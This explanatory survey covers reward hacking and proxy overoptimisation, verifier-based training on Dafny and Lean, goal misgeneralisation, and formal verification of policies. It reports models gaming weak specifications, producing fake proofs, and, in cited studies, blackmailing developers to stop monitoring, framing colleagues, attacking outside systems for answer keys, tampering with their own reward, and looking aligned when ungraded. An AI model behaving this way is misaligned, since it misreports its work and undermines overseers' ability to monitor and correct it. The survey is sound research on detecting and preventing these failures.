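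*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hackability relative to a starting policy, called the *base policy*. The definition requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy imitates human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. Training a few self-driving cars on the proxy teaches them to block the on-ramps, so the cars already on the motorway go faster while those on the ramps never arrive.

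This weaker definition allows a useful guarantee. If we measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the base policy's. It is 0 if they are the same and infinite if the new policy visits anything the base policy never does. With a correlation of 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With the same correlation but χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.1, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ². With a correlation of 0.5, it must reach at least 87% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement.

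The designer has to know ρ, but people can estimate it by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour, without ranking every possible policy. They then have to keep the new policy close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a penalty based on χ² and measured the true reward in five environments (higher is better):

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with χ² penalty |
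|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty reversed this. However, the table gives results for the best penalty strength in each environment, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding that strength. In the chatbot case, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that strong enough optimisation could hack that model too.

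Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead, using a measure called *KL divergence*. This is equivalent to limiting changes in visit frequencies for a single response, but not over many steps, because small changes in actions can together lead to very different states. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time still took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum gain in true reward in general.

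### Repairing the proxy

A designer can correct the proxy wherever training exposes a mistake, instead of keeping the policy close to a base policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) first train a policy on a written proxy. People then compare this policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high, such as the reward for blocking an on-ramp. Training then starts again with the corrected reward.

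Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This holds because people have already compared the two policies, and the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. If the reference policy were better, their answers would have favoured it, and the repeated policy could not still be the best under the repaired reward.

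The proof assumes that people compare every pair of runs without error, judging each run by how far its choices fell short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that the repaired reward agrees with every comparison and that training finds the optimal policy. Even then, it only shows that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

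In experiments with simulated, noisy preferences, policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained on the finished rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments, but in the insulin simulation the true return eventually fell because the policy learned to exploit errors that the comparisons had not covered.

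### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also optimise a proxy without training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse the case in which the proxy score P and the true quality G follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

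where Z is noise that is independent of P. Choosing the answer with the highest P has no effect on the average of Z, which stays at 0. The expected true quality of the chosen answer is therefore ρ times its expected proxy score.

The highest of 4,096 such scores is about 3.6 on average. If the proxy score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the answer it ranks highest has an expected true quality of about 1.8, whereas choosing by true quality would give 3.6. In a simulation with N = 4,096, choosing by the proxy gave 50.2% of the gain from a perfect verifier.

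True quality never collapses here because the proxy score and true quality are assumed to be jointly normal, so every extra point of proxy score adds ρ points of expected quality, no matter how high the score already is. Real proxies can fail at the highest scores. If a reward model greatly overrates one strange kind of answer, the overall correlation may still be 0.5, but the highest-scoring answers will mostly be of that kind.

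Reddy M and Karmakar also tested proxies on small computer programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. In a language with ten instructions, the results from a proxy with a correlation of about 0.5 stopped improving at around N = 256 and were only 32% of a perfect verifier's at N = 4,096. In a language with six instructions, the quality of the chosen program peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. Results from a stronger proxy, tested only in the ten-instruction language, kept improving up to N = 4,096.

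How often the proxy makes extreme errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes simulations that pick the highest-scoring of N answers, with N up to 65,536, where the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error. When the errors were normally distributed, the true value of the chosen answer kept rising with N. With *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are much more common, the true value could fall back toward the average, and in the most extreme case it never rose significantly above average. This happens because the top score then almost always comes from one enormous error unrelated to quality.

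*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, choosing the best of N answers avoids the severe form of this failure, while training with a KL penalty does not. A trained policy can give a tiny probability to answers that the reward model hugely overestimates, which raises its average score a lot but its KL divergence very little. Capping the reward model's score would rule out enormous overestimates, but not smaller ones.

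### Measurements of overoptimisation

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which has the wrong values but always selects the right answer. Experiments are therefore needed to find how far a real reward model can be optimised before the true reward falls.

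In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard experiment. People's judgements are expensive and noisy, so a "gold" reward model takes their place and labels pairs of answers. A proxy model learns from these labels, and a language model is then optimised against the proxy. As optimisation continues, the gold score first rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the gold score's change from its starting value fits the formula

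R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. A little calculus shows that the gain is largest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at d = e^(α/β). So, if the formula holds that far, going about 2.7 times as far as the best point cancels the whole gain, whatever α and β are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model.

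The pattern still appears with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained on medical questions with a checklist of criteria as its reward. The model's score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model for legal reasoning lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong.

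Reddy M and Karmakar measured this decline and tested a partial remedy. They trained a small language model to write programs, using a simple reward model that had learned to predict test results. Over 400 steps, the predicted reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The reward from actually running the tests peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, as the model's answers shrank to about 17 tokens. Another run, in which they refitted the reward model every 25 steps using real test results for 10% of the recent answers, ended with a true reward of 0.397, compared with 0.460 when they trained on the test results directly. These figures come from one run per method. For reward models that learn from people, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

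Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of the answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons. For a KL divergence of at most K, the average true gain can't exceed

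σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit holds however the developer fits the proxy. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of M.

The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

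## Models trained with a proof checker as the reward

When the reward depends on a sound program verifier, a language model earns full reward for a program only if the verifier has proved that the program meets its written specification for every permitted input. This avoids both the exploitable errors of a learned reward model and the gaps in a set of tests. The proof is only about the program, so it stays valid however training later changes the model. After training, a developer can run the verifier on each new program and discard those it rejects. Sound verifiers are therefore the most favourable case for a guarantee based on a reward, and the main remaining question is whether the specification correctly describes what the program should do.

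### Preconditions and postconditions

Most of the experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A *precondition* states what must be true of a program's inputs, and a *postcondition* states what the program guarantees about its result.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list is not empty, and its postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. A correct program meets this specification, but for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the specification allows 14 or 100 as well as 5. Also requiring the result to be in the list would rule out 14 and 100.

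In general, a specification allows output y for input x if

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y),

which means that either the precondition is false or the postcondition is true. The verifier proves that the specification allows everything the program does. It doesn't prove that people want everything the specification allows. A specification that allows unwanted outputs is *incomplete*, which is a different matter from whether the verifier is complete.

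### Training on Dafny tasks

For a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. Each task contained a description in English, a specification and an empty program body. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265. A program earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the precondition or postcondition, or told the verifier to skip the proof.

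Training took about 200,000 calls to the verifier. The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, out of a maximum of 1, and ended at 0.539. These averages include partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify, so the share that verified at the peak was between 53.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many of the other programs compiled.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, recorded at each checkpoint. The answers had become short and repetitive. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. The verifier correctly accepted this program because it met the specification.

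In another task, about the area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal the output of a helper function. The task included that function's code, which computed ab − a − b + 1, so the model's program called it. Tan counts both cases as *specification hacking*, in which a model earns the reward by exploiting the specification instead of solving the intended task. The cowbell program is useless to anyone who wants to pack cowbells, but the farm program returns exactly what its specification asks for, and someone who needed the area could use it. The shortcut still affects what the model learns.

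The five tasks show that the model used these shortcuts, but they are less than 2% of the held-out set, so they don't show how much of the 0.581 came from shortcuts. Tan calls the analysis "diagnostic rather than exhaustive". The automatic check for cheating can't measure that share either, because a program that returns 0 leaves the specification unchanged.

### Filtering out weak specifications

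To repair the training data, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original tasks. This suggests that poor specifications were common in that source, although the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

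Tan then trained on the filtered tasks, first with the same 7-billion-parameter model and later with a larger one that could correct its program using the verifier's error messages.

| Run | Parameters | Attempts per task | Held-out measure | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7 billion | 1 | average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 7 billion | 1 | average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
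| Filtered tasks, with feedback | 30 billion | up to 4 | share of tasks solved | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The second run peaked at 24.7% of the maximum reward and ended at 9.7%, an average reward of 0.097. This may overstate its success, since a model whose programs compiled 97% of the time but never verified would get the same average. The fall from 0.581 doesn't measure how much hacking the filter removed, because the two runs used different held-out tasks and the filtered ones were harder.

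Filtering can also leave the model with less to learn from. The training method samples eight answers to each task and reinforces the better ones, so a task teaches nothing if all eight earn the same reward. If each answer verifies with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% for p = 0.5 but less than 8% for p = 0.01. A loophole makes success more likely, so removing it can eliminate most of the signal that verification provides.

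In the third run, the share of tasks solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. This is a better comparison than the change from 9.7% to 31.1%, which the thesis's abstract describes as an improvement from training with feedback. The model, the number of attempts, the reward and the measure all changed between those two results, and Tan gives a similar warning when discussing them. Even in the third run, the model rarely used the error messages to repair a program. Of 90 successful held-out runs in the logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt.

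### Protecting a given specification

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this kind of training on more substantial specifications. They give the model partial credit for each *proof obligation*, a separate fact that the verifier has to prove. They count the obligations before the model starts, so it can't earn more by setting itself easier ones.

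A separate audit can override the verifier's result. A program that verifies with its specification unchanged scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores at most 0. A program that assumes what it was supposed to prove scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing.

On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A simple pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0% under otherwise identical settings. On a second benchmark, built from reported problems in real Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. These proofs concern a Python model of the required behaviour, not the projects' own code, so they don't guarantee that a repair to the project is correct. When the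 system also had to repair the project, its repairs passed the project's withheld tests for 72.5% of the problems, up from 59.6%.

The audit ensures that the system solves the given task, but it would still accept the cowbell program. Catching that program requires checking the specification before training. *AxDafny* (2026) describes such a check for 250 programming-competition problems. After reviewing the specifications by hand, the developers tested whether a placeholder program or one with a constant or empty output would verify. None did, although the constant-output test applied to only 234 of the problems. This test would have caught the cowbell specification. The manual review caught a subtler mistake in a draft that required a selection of objects but allowed the same object to appear twice.

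### Models that write their own specifications

Some researchers reverse the task by giving the model a finished program and having it write the specification. The easiest way to satisfy the verifier is then to write a *vacuous* specification, meaning one that excludes no behaviour. For example, the postcondition "true" holds for every program, so it always verifies.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with a reward for specifications that compile and verify. The models learned to write postconditions such as "500 is at most 5,000" and "the text 'abc' equals itself". For the largest model, the share of specifications that verified rose from 62.9% to 92.6%, but the share at least as strong as a reference specification rose only from 34.2% to 37.3%.

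Yan and colleagues then added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference, which the verifier tests with two implications:

Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_new

Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_new ⇒ Post_ref)

A specification is at least as strong as the reference if it covers every input that the reference covers and guarantees at least as much about the result for those inputs. With this comparison in the reward, 85.9% of the largest model's specifications verified and 55.3% were at least as strong as the reference. Obviously empty specifications became rare, but weak ones did not. In an analysis of 115 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model, 60 specifications were too weak, 51 could not be proved by the verifier, and only 4 were trivial.

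This safeguard is only as good as the reference specification, which another language model wrote. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The reference requires only that a match exist whenever the program reports one, so a program that always reports "not found" would satisfy it.

Huang and colleagues use tests to reward stronger specifications. They run the program on chosen inputs, replace its outputs with wrong ones and count how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. For the search program, the reference specification rejected two of the eight wrong outputs. A model trained to match or exceed references wrote a specification that rejected five, because it also covered a match in the first position. This specification was stronger than the reference, so improving it would not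 have raised the model's reward. A model trained with the tests wrote a specification that rejected all eight, by requiring the program to report a match exactly when one exists anywhere in the list.

The test-based reward gives 0.2 for a specification that compiles, another 0.3 if it verifies and up to 0.5 for rejecting wrong outputs. Openly vacuous specifications, such as "true", get 0. Without that rule, "true" would receive 0.5, while a meaningful specification that failed to verify would receive only 0.2. The reward for verification is also necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

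On a harder benchmark not used for training, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications verified only 10.4% of the time and rejected only 24.3% of the wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues note that a finite set of tests can't prove a specification complete.

Both methods treat the existing program as correct. In a small study by Yan and colleagues, a trained model wrote a sensible specification for a faulty absolute-value function, and the verifier rejected the function. The rejection would help a programmer find the bug. In training, however, the specification would earn no reward for verification, while one that allowed the bug could.

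### Faults in the checking pipeline

A reward can also be wrong because the software around a proof checker accepts something that is not a proof. In Lean, a small core program called the *kernel* checks proofs, and other software submits them and reports the results. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, examined how reliable those reports are. Using three existing models without further training, they compared plain sampling of proofs with a tree search guided partly by Lean's verdicts. They then audited every accepted proof for unproved assumptions. The table shows results for one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 university competition problems.

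| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed by audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit removed no proofs by the other two models on any of the four benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false successes to the search method, and with 128 attempts the audit removed a similar share from both (44% and 43%). Since they trained no models, the counts show what an unaudited reward would have reinforced, not an effect of training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) does report such faults in training. A model trained with Lean as its reward produced fake proofs that compiled, so its developers began comparing each proof with the original problem statement.

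The proofs that the audit removed did not establish their claims, and a stronger specification would not have prevented them. The cowbell program was a different kind of failure. Its proof was valid but the claim was weak, so a stricter proof check would not have caught it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) makes the same distinction for collections of Lean problems. Its automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible defects in five benchmarks and their variants, and machine-checked proofs confirmed 398 of them. Both totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap. One source of error is subtraction of natural numbers. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Other problems have contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Some defects make a statement impossible to prove, so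 a model trained on it would never earn the reward.

Large projects need protection against both kinds of failure. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), on a major result in quantum complexity theory, used five checks for proof shortcuts and altered statements, and mathematicians also reviewed what the statements meant.

### A sound checker with an incomplete specification

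None of these studies reports a program that earned full reward by violating a specification that a sound verifier had properly checked. But meeting the specification is still a proxy for doing what people want, so the hackability theorems remain relevant. A human programmer usually fills the gaps in a vague specification with common sense, but training favours whatever program the model can most easily find and prove correct, such as one that returns 0 instead of working out how to pack cowbells.

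A verifier can detect some of these gaps. For example, it can try to prove that a specification allows only one output for each permitted input:

if Post(x, y) and Post(x, y′), then y = y′.

The cowbell specification fails this test because it allows every number from 0 upward. The list specification passes once it requires the result to be in the list. Some good specifications also fail, because a task can have several right answers. The postcondition "the result is 0" passes, even for a task where 0 is the wrong answer. Proving that the only permitted output is the right one would require a second specification of what people want, which could also be incomplete.

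## How a trained policy departs from its reward, and how policies are verified

A reward function can be correct in every reachable state and still produce a policy that behaves badly. Training computes the reward only in the states the policy visits, so nothing corrects the policy in the others. Proving how a policy will behave therefore requires analysing the trained policy, usually together with a model of its environment.

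### Policies that earn the same reward in training

A robot that can take three actions, and has 20 states that never come up in training, could have any of 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations of actions in those states. Policies that differ only in those states earn the same return in training, even if the reward function would score them very differently in use. Which policy the robot learns depends on the design of its network, the starting weights and the training algorithm.

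*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in unfamiliar states. In a capability failure, the policy does nothing sensible, for example because it gets stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. This can happen whenever some other feature is correlated with the reward in training but not later. Unlike a policy that hacks its reward, one that misgeneralises scores badly, even on a reward function with no faults.

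### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 and everything else 0, so the reward function matches the designer's goal exactly. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The policy still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

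More varied training made the policy miss the coin much less often, even when only 2% of the levels had the coin in a random position. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. Neither change affected the reward function. The amount of variety needed depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained a policy in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, placing the cheese somewhere in a region around the top right corner. The policy kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

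Langosco and colleagues also examined the two networks used in training the CoinRun system, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the value function. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Its estimates were highest just before the end wall, so the researchers made the wall passable to see whether the policy would stop there. The actor kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. A value function learned this way would be a poor certificate unless it had been checked.

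A policy with the wrong goal can be hard to tell by eye from one with no goal, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a test. They compare how likely the policy's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely it would be under a fixed rule that ignores goals. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered until it hit a memorised path. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

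### Language models that misbehave outside their training tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail, and their prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training.

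Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to the problems. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Misalignment scores rose as models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

The reward was faulty here, unlike in CoinRun, so a better reward might have prevented the problem. But a second set of runs used the same tasks and reward, with an added instruction in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models cheated too, yet their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Two policies trained with the same reward function can therefore cheat on the same tasks and still behave very differently elsewhere. The added instruction may not help every model, since an earlier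 replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it.

A model's stated views did not predict the outcome either. Jose and Stastny trained other models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. Before reinforcement learning, these models' answers endorsed that view even in debates and under hostile prompts. Afterward, the models scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on such documents.

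Similar effects appear in much larger models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. However, the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic has reported a real case of this kind, in which its audits before release did not detect severe misalignment that it found later.

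### Whether a policy pursues its reward

People often describe a trained system as trying to maximise its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is usually a mistake. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which include the one used for CoinRun. In their simplest form, they change the network's weights θ after each action by

θ ← θ + ηR ∇log π(a|s).

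Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, the gradient ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of π(a|s) fastest, R is the return that followed, and η is a small step size. The return sets the size of the update, but the policy need not represent the return. If a CoinRun level ends with a reward of 10, the update makes the moves to the right more likely, whatever computation in the network produced them.

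One objection is that training selects for policies with a high return, so it should eventually select those that care about return. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, the policies that survive are equally good at reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but most people don't make it their overriding aim. Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold for a real system, which would soon destroy itself if it tried every action.

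Turner leaves open how the argument applies to systems that start as pretrained language models. Such a model has already read about graders and tests, so it already has computations like predicting what the checker will accept, which training can strengthen. Training on varied tasks may also favour such a computation, because a habit like "go right" helps in one game, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. A comment on the post *Physics of RL* makes this point, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

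Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. The first copy reads that graders reward a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the second reads the reverse. Their measure is

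gap = (share of the first copy's programs in that style) − (share of the second copy's).

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader's gap grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. Honesty came to depend on the grader too. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could then finish the task only by using it. What the model had read about the grader had much more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

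This is good evidence that more training can make a policy track its reward more closely, although it comes from one training run. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models also hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. That is weaker evidence because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

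A verified reward function would be more useful if policies tracked reward more closely, since they would then aim at something with known properties. But Højmark and colleagues measured sensitivity to what the model *believes* a grader rewards. That belief can differ from the verified formula, and it may not affect the model's behavior when nobody is grading. Developers also cannot infer the model's motive from a high score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) lists several motives that would all score highly in training, including a desire for reward, an almost arbitrary long-term goal and a mixture of habits that depend on the context.

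### Verifying one decision at a time

A proof about the policy can address the network's outputs without addressing its motives. In the simplest form, the user specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier then uses a method such as bound propagation to compute a range that contains every output the network can produce in that region.

Suppose a robot is close to a wall, its network outputs a speed, and any speed above 1 m/s is unsafe. There are three possible results:

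- The computed range is 0.2 to 0.8 m/s. It contains no unsafe speed, so the policy is safe throughout the region.
- The computed range is 1.3 to 1.6 m/s. Every real output lies in this range, so the policy violates the requirement for every input in the region.
- The computed range is 0.7 to 1.2 m/s. This decides nothing, because the highest real output might be 0.9 or 1.1.

In the last case, the verifier splits the region and tries again on the parts.

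A developer may want to know where the policy fails, not just whether it does, in order to retrain it or guard against those states. Marzari and colleagues report that on one small benchmark, VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. A method called PREMAP found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds with no errors, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On policies for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, PREMAP found only about 75%, so this kind of map can miss many unsafe inputs.

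### From single decisions to whole runs

Small risks add up over a long run. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of completing 10,000 steps safely is only about 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

A policy that never takes an immediately harmful action can still cause an accident, because the decision that makes the accident unavoidable may come several steps earlier. Suppose a car is closing in on the car ahead at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 100 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 400/200 = 2 metres to stop closing in. If the gap is 1.5 metres, the cars haven't touched, but no action can prevent a collision. A check that looks only for collisions in the current state would pass this state. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the set of all such states the *losing set* in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair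 of Learned Controllers*.

*Closed-loop reachability* deals with this by analyzing the policy and the environment together. It starts from a set of initial states, bounds the actions the policy could take there, uses the transition model to bound the next states, and repeats. If no set contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the steps covered. If a new set also lies inside the previous one, the proof holds for runs of any length, as it did for the water tank.

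Errors in a verifier's bounds build up over successive steps. Suppose a robot is at position x on a line, with its target at 0, and the policy moves it by −0.5x at each step. Its distance from the target halves every time, so a robot that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of the target after ten steps. A verifier that bounds the position and the move separately gets a position between −1 and 1, a move between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. These separate bounds don't account for the robot always moving toward the target. The computed range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58.

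Splitting the starting range, or tracking how the move depends on the position, gives much tighter bounds but takes more computation. Marzari and colleagues call this the main trade-off in verifying whole runs, and note that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing the methods.

### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A *barrier function* avoids following the run step by step. It gives each state a number B, and the states with B below 0 count as inside the barrier. Three conditions make it a proof of safety:

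1. Every initial state is inside.
2. Every unsafe state is outside.
3. No step that the policy takes from a state inside leads outside.

The states inside then form an inductive invariant, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A neural network verifier may be able to check the third condition, because it concerns only single steps.

For the car, let p be the gap in metres and w the speed at which it is closing. A suitable function is

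B = w²/200 − p,

the distance needed to stop closing in minus the distance available. Any collision state has p ≤ 0, so B is at least 0 there and the second condition holds. For the third, suppose the policy always brakes fully. After t seconds, the closing speed is w − 100t and the gap is p − wt + 50t². Putting these into the formula gives w²/200 − p again, so B stays the same however long the car brakes. A car that starts inside therefore stays inside.

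A trained policy usually brakes less, to keep the ride comfortable. With a gap of 3 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, B is 2 − 3 = −1, so the car is inside the safe set. If the policy then coasts for a tenth of a second, the gap shrinks to 1 metre and B rises to 1. The third condition fails at that step, before any collision but too late to avoid one.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system reaches a target or settles there. It assigns each state a number V that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls fast enough to approach 0 as the system runs. For the robot that halves its distance to the target at each step, V = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each time. V can fall as required even if the robot enters unsafe states. If positions from 3 to 5 are unsafe, a robot that starts at 8 moves to 4 on its first step. A barrier condition doesn't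 prove that the robot reaches the target, because a robot that never moves from 8 also satisfies it.

A Lyapunov function can sometimes also be used to construct a barrier. If the robot always starts between −2 and 2, V is at most 4 at the start and at least 9 in the unsafe positions. Since V never rises, the function V − 5 then meets all three barrier conditions. For systems with random outcomes, supermartingales serve a similar purpose.

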